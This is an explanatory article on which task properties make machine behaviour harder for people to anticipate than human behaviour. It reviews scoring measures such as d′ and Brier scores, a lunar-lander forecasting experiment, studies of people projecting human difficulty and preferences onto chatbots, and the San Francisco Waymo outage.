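# Which task properties make machine behavior harder to anticipate than human behavior

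## What does it mean to anticipate an agent, and how is it measured?

Predictability is the degree to which someone can foresee what another agent, human or machine, will do. It matters wherever people supervise machines. A safety driver in an automated car or an office worker checking a chatbot's output can step in usefully only if they have some idea of what the system is about to do, or at least of when it is about to fail. People have a lifetime of practice at predicting one another, but they have less practice with machines and find them stranger. This raises the question of which kinds of task make machines harder to predict than people.

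An observer is a person who forecasts what an agent will do. The predictability gap is the observers' score for forecasting humans minus their score for forecasting machines, where the same observers forecast both at the same task. A positive gap means that the machines are harder to anticipate.

### Predictable to whom?

A claim about predictability has to specify the agent, the observer, the information the observer has, and the forecast target (what the observer must foresee). *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which proposed the subject as a research field, illustrates why with six imaginary self-driving cars. All six have the same average success, 62.5%, but they fail in different situations. One has trouble on winding roads and another in fog. Two more are affected by both conditions, and the last two show no pattern that a simple rule could capture. A passenger who knows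 only how winding the road is can predict the first car's failures well, but not the second's. With a weather report, the same passenger can also predict the second car's failures easily, even though the car hasn't changed.

The paper's formal definition starts from a family F of possible predictors, limited by a budget b of data, memory, time or computing power. Each predictor p̂ states a probability for the outcome v, and a function S sets the penalty for stating the wrong one. The agent's unpredictability relative to that family is then

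Q = min E[S(p̂, v)], with the minimum taken over all p̂ in F_b,

or in words, the smallest average penalty that any predictor within the budget can reach. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) builds on the same idea to measure what a fact is worth to a limited observer: how much the best achievable forecast improves once the observer has it. Both definitions concern the best predictor in a class. Experiments with people measure something humbler, the score that actual observers reach, and that may fall well short of the best.

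Some researchers define predictability without reference to an observer. In the study of complex systems, it means the upper limit on the accuracy of any forecast, which is a property of the system alone (Xu, Bi and colleagues, *Predictability of Complex Systems*, 2025). That limit is worth knowing, but it is little help to a supervisor whose forecasts cannot get near it.

### Four forecast targets at a dark junction

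On December 20, 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. A pedestrian at a dark junction, watching cars approach with and without drivers, could try to predict a car's next action, such as whether it will stop at the line. The pedestrian could also try to predict a sequence of actions, such as stopping, waiting for the car on the right, edging forward and crossing. Other possible targets are an outcome, such as whether the car will have cleared the junction a minute from now, or an error, such as pulling out in front of somebody or blocking the crossing.

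The same car can be easy to anticipate in one of these senses and hard in another. Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes software that treats dark signals as four-way stops, and reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 of them on the day of the outage. A pedestrian who knew the rule could have forecast a car's next action with some confidence, but the outcome was harder to forecast. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports that over 1,500 of the taxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, and that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. A passage from Waymo's account, quoted by the internet law center Stanford CIS, gives part of the cause. The software sometimes requests confirmation before the car proceeds, and the outage produced a spike in these requests, which led to a backlog that nobody on the sidewalk could see.

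A human driver might well show the opposite pattern, rolling over the line without fully stopping but almost certainly leaving within a minute. This is a guess, because these counts cover only machines. They also don't give a failure rate for the machines, because one is a count of crossings and the other a count of cars.

Experimenters have to choose what observers will predict, and that choice limits what the results can show. For instance, in *Human control redressed*, Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023) asked observers to predict whether a simulated spacecraft would land, not which engine would fire next.

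### Scoring the forecasts

The obvious score is accuracy, the share of forecasts that come true. Its weakness is that an observer who always predicts the same outcome will score that outcome's base rate, which is how often it occurs. Suppose a delivery robot makes 100 trips and fails on 10 of them, and three observers try to predict which trips will fail.

| Observer | Failures flagged (of 10) | Successes flagged by mistake (of 90) | Accuracy | d′ |
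|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always forecasts success | 0 | 0 | 90% | 0 |
| Picks out 20 doubtful trips | 8 | 12 | 86% | 1.95 |
| Always forecasts failure | 10 | 90 | 10% | 0 |

By accuracy the first observer wins, without having noticed anything. The second is the only one a robot company should want to employ.

Two rates show this. The hit rate H is the share of failures that the observer flags, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of successes that the observer flags by mistake. For the second observer, H is 0.80 and F is 12 out of 90, or 0.13. Neither rate is enough alone. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing people who work with AI, warns that a test which counts only hits rewards suspicion. The third observer in the table, for example, gets a perfect hit rate by flagging everything.

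The sensitivity index d′ (read "d-prime") combines the two:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. For the second observer, d′ is 0.84 − (−1.11), or 1.95. An observer whose hit rate equals the false-alarm rate cannot tell failures from successes and has a d′ of zero. The criterion, −½[z(H) + z(F)], measures how readily the observer predicts failure, regardless of skill. The second observer's criterion is 0.13, which indicates a slight reluctance to predict failure.

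z is infinite at 0 and 1, so the table's zeros for the two constant guessers are a convention. The usual correction adds one half to each count and one to each total. When failures are rare, d′ can depend more on this correction than on the observer, which is a good reason to estimate it over many cases. For the first observer, the correction turns 0 of 10 into 0.045 and 0 of 90 into 0.005, which gives a d′ of about 0.85 even though that observer detected no failures.

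Observers who give probabilities need a different measure. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if not. Perfect prediction scores 0, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning observers do best by stating the probabilities they believe. Lower scores are better, so anyone computing a predictability gap from them has to reverse the sign.

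The base rate also affects the Brier score. If a robot succeeds on 90% of its trips, an observer who gives every trip a 90% chance of success scores 0.09, which looks excellent but reflects no knowledge of any particular trip. If the robot failed half the time, an observer who always said 50% would score 0.25. Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025), in *PredictaBoard*, a benchmark for forecasting the errors of language models, call the Brier score inconvenient for comparing systems for this reason. They also describe a rescaled version, Winkler's score, on which always quoting the average scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1. This matters for comparisons between people and machines because, if the machine succeeds more often, observers can score better on it without understanding it any better.

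Calibration is a narrower standard. An observer meets it if, for example, about 80% of the trips given an 80% chance of success do succeed. The observer who always says 90% is perfectly calibrated for the robot but cannot identify which trips will fail. That takes discrimination, the ability to give successes higher probabilities than failures. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, had 15 AI models released up to mid-2026 rate their own confidence after each task. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, but on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks, discrimination did not, and in some of the newest models it got worse. The models were judging their own work, so these results are not evidence about human observers.

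### Where the errors come from

A forecast of an agent's behavior can be wrong for three reasons. The agent may behave partly at random. The observer may have a wrong model of the agent, for example by expecting a driverless taxi to handle a dark junction as a cautious person would. Or the observer may have the right model but too little information or time to apply it, like a pedestrian who knows that the taxi sends confirmation requests but cannot see how long the queue is.

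Randomness in an agent's behavior limits how accurately anyone can forecast it. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The best possible forecast is a 70% chance of heads on every toss. Its expected Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, not much better than the 0.25 that someone who knows nothing about the coin would get by forecasting 50%.

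What counts as random depends on the observer. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a strong pseudorandom number generator, a program that produces random-looking digits from a secret starting value. Anyone who has the starting value can compute every digit, but an observer without it, and with realistic computing power, cannot distinguish the output from true chance. In forecasting, then, stochasticity means the variation that remains when everything a given observer can see is held fixed. If that observer is shown more, some of the variation may turn out to have been due to missing information.

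Training can correct an observer's wrong model, given feedback, and help the observer make better use of the available information and time. It cannot lower the floor or supply facts that nobody displays. The best evidence on which of these improvements happens comes from forecasts of world events, not of agents at a task. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) analyzes forecasting tournaments sponsored by the U.S. intelligence community and divides forecasters' errors into bias, information and noise. In its example, a forecaster must give the chance that a fair coin will land heads twice, which is 25%. A forecaster who thinks the coin favors heads 60 to 40 says 36%, which is bias. One who learns the first toss can say 0% if it was tails or 50% if it was heads, which is information. One who reacts to an unrelated toss adds noise, which comes from the forecaster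 rather than the coin.

Across 191 questions, individuals trained in probabilistic reasoning had an average Brier score of 0.19, against 0.21 for those without training (lower is better). Almost all of the improvement came from less noise (6.2%), with 0.8% from less bias and none from better information, even though the training was designed to reduce bias. This breakdown depends on a statistical model. Satopää and colleagues acknowledge that its noise term could include effects the model omits, though their checks on simulated and experimental data make that less likely.

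This kind of inconsistency belongs to the third source of error, in which the forecaster has a usable model but applies it differently from day to day. It is far from certain that the finding carries over to forecasts of machines. If it does, a short course might make observers more consistent well before it improves their understanding of the machine.

### Feeling able to predict

Observers also have a sense of how well they can predict a system, and that sense can be badly wrong. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) presents a questionnaire that measures three facets of this sense. Epistemic predictability is the feeling of having seen enough of the system, aleatory predictability is the feeling that the system behaves consistently, and effective predictability is the overall feeling of knowing what it will do. The final questionnaire has six statements, two per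 facet, each rated on seven levels of agreement.

In the first study, 200 people each saw examples from one of five versions of an invented classifier that sorted colored shapes into class A or class B. The versions differed in how many examples people saw and in how consistent the classifier was, and the ratings differed accordingly. Scores on the scale's facets correlated at 0.88 to 0.90, so for most purposes the scale yields a single number.

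In the second study, another 200 people saw 20 decisions by a simple program that labels restaurant reviews positive or negative by adding up scores for their words, and then forecast its decisions on new reviews. People's ratings of how well they could predict the program were effectively unrelated to how well they did predict it, with a correlation of 0.05. Adding random noise to the program's word scores made people's forecasts clearly worse but did not change their ratings. People who saw the important words as a heatmap gave higher ratings than people who saw the same information as a bar chart, but their forecasts were no better.

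Only 25 people saw each noisy version, so the study could have missed a modest fall in ratings, although that number was enough to show the fall in correctness. After a statistical model accounted for trust and other factors, higher ratings still went with somewhat better forecasts, while higher trust went with worse ones. Schuff and colleagues suspect that people's own reading of a review made them falsely confident about how the program processed it. Meaningless shapes don't give people a reading of their own to rely on. These results concern only machines, and specifically a word-counting program.

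### Explainability and reliability are different things

Explainability concerns why a system did something, usually after the event. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* argues that when a delivery robot fails to deliver a parcel, the key question is whether anyone could have anticipated the failure, not whether someone can explain it later. Xu and colleagues repeat a saying from economics that no theory can predict a crisis, but many can explain one. Prediction is also possible without explanation. As Kandul and colleagues note, an observer can forecast a machine's behavior from its track record without any idea of how it works.

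In everyday use, reliability means how dependably a system does its job. Pacchiardi and colleagues compare two driving systems. One always detects pedestrians by day but often misses them at night. The other does better on average but fails at random. They judge the first safer because its driver knows when to take over. But a system that always fails is perfectly predictable and useless, so their benchmark measures reliability and predictability together. It calculates the share of tasks a user can give the system while keeping errors below a chosen limit, using forecasts of its performance to hold back the rest.

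Engineers sometimes use "predictability" differently. Rabanser and colleagues treat it as one of four parts of reliability, along with consistency, robustness and safety, and define it as how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. An agent could do well on that measure and still act in ways observers don't expect.

### Five features of the task

Five features of a task could plausibly widen or narrow the gap in predictability between machines and people. The first is stochasticity, which means that an agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, leaves some of the choice to chance. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations the agent now faces and those in which it trained or people observed it. Action granularity is how finely a forecast divides behavior, from single control inputs to whole plans. The horizon is the number of steps, or the length of time,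 between the forecast and the behavior. Finally, some machines use superhuman strategies, which outperform the best human play and which skilled people would not choose, so observers who rely on their own expertise may predict the wrong move.

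## Are machines harder to anticipate than people when the same observers forecast both?

The best evidence that machines are harder to anticipate than people is a single experiment by Kandul and colleagues. In it, 119 people watched an AI and a person land a simulated spacecraft, and forecast which landings would succeed. Their forecasts were about 9 percentage points less accurate for the AI. That gap seems reliable for the landings these people saw, but it is much less certain what caused it or whether it would appear with another machine, pilot or game.

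### How the experiment worked

The game, lunar lander, is a standard test problem for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. The player has limited time to land a spacecraft between two flags by firing its main and side engines. Kandul and colleagues chose it partly because few participants would have played it. The participants were students, who took part at the ETH Decision Science Lab in June 2022.

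Each student first played 30 practice rounds, with feedback but no pay. They landed 10.5% of the time on average, and most never landed at all.

The researchers then told the students that an AI and a human operator had each played the same game many times, and showed them recordings of 20 landings by each, in separate blocks. Each recording stopped at a random point between 50% and 75% of the way through, and the student forecast whether the landing would succeed. Students got no feedback. At the end, a random draw picked one landing from each block, and a correct forecast of it paid 8 Swiss francs. Before seeing their results, the students also guessed how many of their 20 forecasts in each block were right, with a small bonus for coming within one.

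Some students could see on the screen throughout whether the AI or the human was flying, while the others never learned who was. Comparing the two groups shows whether just knowing that a machine is flying makes forecasts worse.

The researchers also kept the two agents' success rates equal. An AI trained on this game normally lands far more reliably than a person, so they adapted the environment until the AI did no better than the human operator. In each block, 12 of the 20 landings succeeded, and each student saw the successes and failures in the same order for both agents. An observer who always made the same guess would therefore have scored the same for both.

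The paper describes how the researchers randomized the order of successes and failures, but not whether the AI's block or the human's came first. If the AI's block always came first, the students may have been more practiced by the time they reached the human's. They received no feedback, though, so they had little to learn from.

### What the students got right and what they believed

The table gives the share of forecasts that came true.

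| Identity of the agent | AI successes | Human successes | AI failures | Human failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | 61.6% | 69.8% | 54.2% | 65.9% |
| Hidden | 58.6% | 65.6% | 57.5% | 66.2% |

The AI was harder to forecast in every comparison, and each difference is statistically significant (p < 0.01). In a regression that pools both groups of students, the gap is 9 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1. The gap is unchanged after adjusting for age, gender and education.

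On average, the students guessed that they had done equally well on both agents, though they had predicted the human better. Their guesses were close to their actual performance for the AI and slightly too low for the human, so they weren't overrating their grasp of the machine.

Students who were better at the game did not forecast more accurately. A student who landed 10 percentage points more often in practice expected to get about 2 percentage points more of the forecasts right, but did not. Kandul and colleagues wanted to know whether training people at a task would make them better at predicting others who do it, and this result is some evidence against that. It is not a strong test, because few of the students could land at all and the sample contained hardly any experts. The regression also has a single skill coefficient for both agents, so if skilled players were better at forecasting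 the human and worse at forecasting the AI, the two effects could have cancelled out.

### Would constant guessing have done better?

Kandul and colleagues compare the students' predictions with random guessing, which would be right 50% of the time, and the students did better than that for both agents. But predicting "success" every time would have been right 60% of the time. The paper mentions this in a footnote and adds that no student did it, but doesn't compare the students' scores with the 60% figure. The numbers below make that comparison. They are calculated from the paper's group averages and do not appear in the paper.

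| Agent | Identity | Overall accuracy | Landings forecast to succeed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Disclosed | 58.6% | 55% | 0.40 |
| Human | Disclosed | 68.2% | 56% | 0.93 |
| AI | Hidden | 58.2% | 52% | 0.41 |
| Human | Hidden | 65.8% | 53% | 0.82 |

With disclosure, the students' overall accuracy was 58.6% for the AI (0.6 × 61.6 + 0.4 × 54.2) and, with the same weights, 68.2% for the human operator. Always answering "success" would have scored 60%. Although the students had watched more than half of each landing, their forecasts of the AI fell slightly below that baseline, by a margin too small to mean much. Their forecasts of the human operator beat it by about 8 points.

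In fairness to the students, nobody had told them the base rate, and their own crashes would hardly have led them to expect 60%. The sensitivity index d′ avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how often landings succeed. Taking failure as the event to detect, the hit rate for the AI with disclosure is 0.542 and the false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.616 = 0.384, which gives

d′ = z(0.542) − z(0.384) = 0.11 + 0.29 = 0.40

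For the human, d′ is z(0.659) − z(0.302) = 0.93, more than twice as high as for the AI. If an observer saw clips of two landings, only one of which would fail, and had to pick the failure, they would be right about 61% of the time with the AI and 74% with the human, under the usual assumptions behind d′.

Observers would have forecast the AI poorly even if they had known the base rate. On the same assumptions, an observer with a d′ of 0.40 who knew that 60% of landings succeeded, and used that fact optimally, would be right about 62% of the time. The equivalent figure for forecasts of the human operator is 69%.

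The errors would also make the students' forecasts of the AI a poor alarm for a supervisor. When students knew that the AI was flying and predicted a failure, the landing failed slightly less than half the time, compared with 59% for the human. But a missed failure was no worse for the students than a false alarm, and Kandul and colleagues point out that real supervisors of a mostly reliable machine would concentrate on catching its mistakes.

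All these figures are calculated as if the students were one average observer. If students differed in how readily they forecast failure, d′ from pooled rates is lower than the average of their individual values. This should lower d′ for both agents, so it is unlikely to have created the difference between them.

### Did the AI's landing style cause the gap?

Kandul and colleagues attribute the gap to how the AI flew. It tended to steer outside the flags and then slide the craft along the ground to the middle. Humans often tried to steady the craft in the center of the screen and then lower it between the flags. The researchers gave the AI only the goal of landing as often as possible, and the sliding emerged from training.

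The students who didn't know who was flying provide some support for this. They forecast the AI 7.7 points worse than people, compared with 9.6 points for students who knew. Most of the gap must therefore come from something the recordings showed rather than from the label "AI".

Over the whole block, students forecast success for 55% of the AI's landings and 56% of the human's, and the figures were almost as close when the agent's identity was hidden. But they were worse at telling the AI's good landings from its bad ones. The similar forecast rates count against a simple version of the explanation, in which a craft drifting outside the flags looks as if it is about to miss, because students would then have forecast failure more often for the AI. They may, however, have expected misses at first and adjusted after a few landings.

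Familiarity could produce the same result. Before the forecasts began, each student had made 30 attempts and seen how they turned out. Their only experience of the AI was a few introductory examples, and without feedback they couldn't learn more as they forecast. If familiarity explains the gap, the gap might shrink after students spent an afternoon watching the AI, even if its style stayed the same.

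Observers may also have done worse on the AI because its slide comes late in the landing. If the recording stops 60% of the way through, the AI may not yet have made the maneuver that decides the outcome, whereas a human pilot hovering steadily over the flags has done much of the hard part. Even an ideal observer would then predict the AI's landings less accurately, because the clips would contain less information about how they end. A computer program trained to forecast outcomes from the same clips could have shown how much information they contained, but the paper reports no such benchmark.

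Separating these explanations would take an experiment that varies the style, for instance by training an AI to descend like a person or asking a person to slide. *Predictive Mechanisms Are Not Involved the Same Way during Human-Human vs. Human-Machine Interactions* (2017), a review, describes a similar experiment on a different task. Sciutti and colleagues showed people films of a person or a humanoid robot called iCub handling an object, and asked them to judge the object's weight. The object looked the same in every film but weighed between 100 and 400 grams. The researchers had programmed the robot's movements to vary with the weight as a person's do, and people judged the weight as accurately from the robot as from the human.

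So a machine that moves like a person can be as easy to interpret as a person, at least in that setting. This fits the explanation based on landing style, but judging an object's weight from a movement is easier than forecasting how an unfinished maneuver will end.

### One AI and probably one pilot

The 119 observers make the estimate precise for these recordings but not for machines and people in general, because the experiment sampled observers, not agents. Similarly, if 119 people guessed the ages of one Swede and one Dane and did worse on the Dane, that wouldn't show that Danes' ages are harder to guess in general.

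The AI was one neural network with one learned policy. The number of human pilots is less clear. The researchers told the students about "a human operator", but the paper also uses the phrase "human operator(s)" and describes the recordings as expert trials. Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023) released the public dataset as *AI_human_predictability*. The main variables listed in its description include whether the operator was human or AI, but none identifies an individual pilot. The human recordings most likely came from a single skilled player.

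That player was far from typical, landing 60% of the time, about six times as often as the students. In *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024), a paper on software that helps people steer, eight people played lunar lander with joysticks and reached the landing site only 14% of the time without help. An expert's controlled descent may be unusually easy to predict. If so, a less skilled pilot would have narrowed the gap, but nobody has checked this.

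The AI wasn't typical either, because the researchers had adapted the game to keep its success rate low. A better policy would rarely fail, and the experiment doesn't show whether anyone could spot those rare failures.

The study also provides little evidence about which task features make machines harder to anticipate. The students forecast only the outcome, and the paper doesn't report whether the recorded policy chose its actions partly at random. The only relevant feature that varied was the cutoff, because a recording that stopped halfway left more of the landing to forecast than one that stopped at 75%. Splitting the forecasts by cutoff would have given a small test of the effect of forecast horizon, but the paper reports no such analysis, and the cutoff is not among the main variables in the dataset's description.

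### What other comparisons exist?

Nobody seems to have replicated the experiment. Kandul and colleagues presented the same study at a cognitive science conference in 2023. Very few other studies have the same observers forecast both people and machines. The closest later work is a small appendix experiment in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024), which used exam-style questions and also found better forecasts for people than for machines.

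Several related studies do not allow a direct comparison. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), people forecast human players in one experiment and scripted agents in another. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), each participant estimated the performance of either a person or an AI, not both. Some participants in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) said automated cars were harder to read than cars with human drivers, but the researchers did not check these impressions against what the cars did next.

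The most informative of these indirect comparisons concerns economic choices. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) asked 300 Americans to predict the average choices of an AI chatbot acting on behalf of a user. The chatbot was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, but participants were not told this. Eight months later, 300 other people predicted the average choices of human participants in nine of the same problems. In all nine, the average prediction was closer to the actual average for the human participants than for the chatbot. Here are four of those problems.

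| Problem | Forecast for GPT-4o | GPT-4o's average | Forecast for people | People's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens bet out of 100, with a 35% chance of tripling the bet | 36 | 12 | 33 | 31 |
| Tokens given to a stranger out of 100 | 32 | 49 | 24 | 20 |
| Rate of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other | 51% | 10% | 56% | 55% |
| Guess at two-thirds of the average guess, from 0 to 100 | 49 | 24 | 49 | 49 |

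Averages make the forecasters look more accurate than they were, because one person's overestimate cancels another's underestimate. The published standard deviations allow a rough estimate of a single forecaster's typical (root-mean-square) error. In the betting problem, this error is about 35 tokens when predicting GPT-4o and 22 when predicting people, a much smaller gap than the average errors of 25 and 2 suggest.

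He and colleagues advise against making much of the difference, because the two groups took part at different times and differed in demographics such as average age (37 in one and 44 in the other). Participants also forecast an average over many choices, so the result doesn't show how well they could predict a single decision. Still, only a large difference between the groups could explain the result in the prisoner's dilemma, where forecasts missed GPT-4o's rate of cooperation by 41 points and people's by 1. The forecasts were often similar for GPT-4o and people. In the guessing game, both groups expected an average of about 49, which was almost exactly right for people but twice GPT-4o's actual average.

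## Why do expectations formed on people fail for machines?

A teacher who sees a student solve a hard equation will expect the student to manage simple sums. This kind of inference is usually reliable for people but often isn't for machines. Human projection means predicting a machine's behavior as if the same things were hard, similar or preferable for a machine as for people. It partly explains why people predict chatbots' behavior badly, although the chatbot also matters.

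### What one mistake reveals

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, model how an observer judges an agent's ability from its successes and failures. The observer assumes that the agent has a single level of ability in a field such as mathematics, and that each task has a level of difficulty. The chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Solving a hard problem is then stronger evidence of high ability than solving an easy one, and failing an easy problem is stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one.

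As an invented example, suppose an agent is equally likely to be strong or weak. Strong agents solve 98% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while weak agents solve 80% of easy problems and 10% of hard ones. An observer sees one answer, uses Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence) to revise the odds that the agent is strong, and forecasts the agent's success on another hard problem.

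| What the observer sees | Chance that the agent is strong | Forecast for another hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 35% |
| Easy problem solved | 55% | 38% |
| Easy problem failed | 9% | 15% |
| Hard problem solved | 86% | 53% |
| Hard problem failed | 31% | 25% |

This reasoning is sensible for people, and the statistical models behind most standardized tests work in much the same way. It is sensible for a machine only if the machine fails more often on problems that people find hard.

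Projection enters through the difficulty that the observer assigns to the machine's task:

perceived difficulty = λ × (difficulty for people) + (1 − λ) × (difficulty for the machine)

Here λ is the degree of projection. When λ is 0, the observer judges the machine by what is hard for the machine, and when λ is 1, by what is hard for people. People can also project onto each other. Dreyfuss and Raux give the example of a native speaker who hears a foreigner make a basic grammar mistake and wrongly infers a poor education.

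### Forecasting a chatbot's mathematics

Dreyfuss and Raux compared ChatGPT 3.5 (the August 2023 version) with online participants on 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school test. They measured each problem's difficulty as the share of participants who got it wrong. ChatGPT got 82% right, against 67% for people. It failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, so knowing how hard people found a problem was almost no help in predicting whether ChatGPT would solve it.

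One group of 222 participants forecast how a randomly chosen person did on ten problems, and a separate group of 911 forecast how ChatGPT did. Participants tried the problems themselves and estimated the chance that the person or ChatGPT had solved each one. For each additional percentage point of difficulty for humans, the estimated chance of success fell by 0.65 percentage points for a person and 0.32 for ChatGPT.

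The true figure is 1 for people, because difficulty is measured as the share of people who fail, and close to 0 for ChatGPT. Participants therefore misjudged the effect of difficulty by about a third of a point in both cases. Relying on human difficulty still puts a person's likely successes and failures in roughly the right order, but the order it gave for ChatGPT was nearly useless. Participants' forecasts about people predicted what happened much better than their forecasts about ChatGPT did.

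Participants expected ChatGPT to solve 80% of the problems on average, which was very close to its actual rate. But they expected it to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest, so they trusted it too much on the problems that people find easy.

The slope may be smaller for ChatGPT because people partly discount human difficulty when they think about machines, or simply because they expect machines to be good at mathematics. The second explanation is consistent with the results for participants forecasting people, among whom the most optimistic tenth had a slope of 0.35, almost the same as for ChatGPT.

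Participants also revised their forecasts as the model predicts. After seeing ChatGPT solve one of the hardest problems, they raised their forecast for a different problem by about 13 points more than after seeing it solve one of the easiest. A failure on an easy problem lowered the forecast by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. (Both figures are calculated from the published regression coefficients.)

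People apply human standards of what counts as a reasonable mistake to machines, as well as human standards of difficulty. Dewey, a parenting chatbot, sometimes misreads a question. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is as useless as advice on baby food, but a person might misread the question that way. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents real conversations with Dewey. Some parents saw useless answers that were fairly reasonable by human standards, and others saw equally useless answers that were less reasonable. Of those who saw the less reasonable answers, 39% then chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the more reasonable ones. This pessimism was unwarranted for Dewey, since parents rated most of its answers as very useful, but that doesn't show whether strange mistakes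 are a bad sign in chatbots generally.

### All or nothing

An observer who assumes that one ability determines performance on every task will find it hard to divide work between people and a machine. After seeing the machine beat people at hard problems, the observer will expect it to beat them at easy ones too. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that if a user fully projects human expectations onto the machine, giving it only one of two kinds of task is never a stable choice, even when it is the best one. The user will conclude from any results that the machine is better than people at both kinds or worse at both.

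They then tried to weaken projection by changing how the AI was presented. Participants assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to either a person or an AI and saw whether their pick succeeded. Half the problems were easy for people, who solved 78% of them, and half were hard, of which people solved 23%. The AI solved 66% of both kinds, so the best plan was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI. Some participants saw the AI as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing. Others saw a "black box", described in the instructions without any human reference.

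At the end, participants chose which of ten easy and ten hard problems to give to the AI. In the Morgan group, 34% gave it all twenty, compared with 15% in the black-box group. The share who chose the best division was 55% in the Morgan group and 73% in the black-box group.

These figures come from 117 people. An earlier sample of 309 showed the same fall in over-adoption but no rise in the share choosing the best division. Dreyfuss and Raux think the earlier participants hadn't realized which problems were hard for people, so they labeled the problems "grade school" and "high school" for the second sample. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the first results. The black-box description also made people less optimistic about the AI in general, although adjusting for this barely changed the effect on over-adoption.

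The mistake also lowered the expected score only slightly. By the success rates above, the best division would yield an average of 14.4 correct answers out of 20, and giving everything to the AI would yield 13.2. Participants may therefore not have tried very hard to tell the two apart.

### Inferences across subjects

Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 examples of how people generalize about language models across 79 tasks, from law to logic puzzles. Each participant estimated the chance that a model would answer one question correctly, saw whether it had answered another correctly, and could then revise the estimate. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions led to no revision. When people did revise, their reasons sometimes sounded like human projection, as in "The LLM had a problem with an easy question".

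The researchers wanted to know which models people would misuse as a result. They trained BERT, a small language model, to imitate the participants' revisions, and compared the simulated beliefs with the answers of eight larger models. Their score for each question is

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, b is the believed chance that it is right, and α sets how heavily wrong answers count. With equal weights, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.57. With weights suited to a user who wants 99% confidence before relying on a model, it had the worst.

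Vafa and colleagues conclude that more capable models can do worse where mistakes are costly, because people become overconfident in them. But scores in that setting ranged only from 0.379 for GPT-4 to 0.392 for Alpaca, a much weaker model. This small difference is weak evidence for the conclusion, especially since people's beliefs were simulated.

The main survey covered only machines. The appendix experiment compared people and machines directly on two tasks, high-school chemistry and simple logical deduction. The researchers gathered answers from 15 people and from language models, and told observers that each example came from a person or an AI, without saying which.

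Across 585 pairs of questions, observers' confident forecasts were more accurate for people than for the models. People failed more often than the models when observers were confident of failure, and succeeded more often when observers were confident of success. A difference in overall success rates can't explain this pattern alone, because an agent with a higher rate would succeed more often in both cases. The label "AI" can't explain it either. The pattern is good evidence of a gap in predictability on these two tasks, though 15 people is a small sample of human agents.

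### Projecting preferences

Economic choices often have no right answer, so people who forecast a machine's choices cannot be projecting only their own sense of difficulty. He and colleagues found that people project their own preferences. In each of the nine problems that participants had also faced themselves, their average forecast for GPT-4o was closer to their own average choice than to GPT-4o's. On a scale from 0 (the forecast matched people's choices) to 1 (it matched GPT-4o's), the nine problems scored between 0.08 and 0.20.

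Participants also projected their individual tastes onto GPT-4o. Somebody who gave a stranger 10 tokens more than average expected GPT-4o to give about 3.5 more. Participants' generosity in earlier problems also predicted their forecasts for a gift problem they had never faced, so they weren't just repeating remembered answers. Something similar may happen in games of skill, if people expect a stronger player to choose what they would choose themselves.

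Frequent AI users and paying subscribers predicted GPT-4o's behavior no more accurately than anyone else. This may be because hardly anyone uses a chatbot to play a prisoner's dilemma, so few would have seen how it plays.

He and colleagues also tested three other models on the same problems. The results complicate this account, especially for the two strategic games, where the best choice depends on what others do.

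| Problem | Participants' own average | Their forecast for the AI | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% | 93% | 0% | 50% |
| Guess at two-thirds of the average guess | 51 | 49 | 24 | 34 | 22 | 33 |
| Tokens given to a stranger out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 | 31 | 89 | 0 |

In the guessing game, all four models chose much lower numbers than participants expected, so participants seem to have misunderstood how chatbots play. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, one model almost always cooperated and another never did, so no single forecast could have suited them all. A guess near the middle was reasonable for participants who didn't know which chatbot they were forecasting. Their forecasts for that game would have looked excellent if the researchers had scored them against Gemini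 1.5 Flash.

### Do people understand people as well as they think?

Some of the perceived difference between people and machines may be an illusion. In *The Human Black-Box*, Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) argue that people believe they understand human decisions better than algorithmic ones even when both are opaque to them. They asked participants to rate their understanding of how a person or an algorithm makes a decision, both before and after trying to explain the process. Ratings fell more after the explanation when the decision-maker was human. The proposed cause is that people project their own way of deciding onto other people more readily than onto algorithms.

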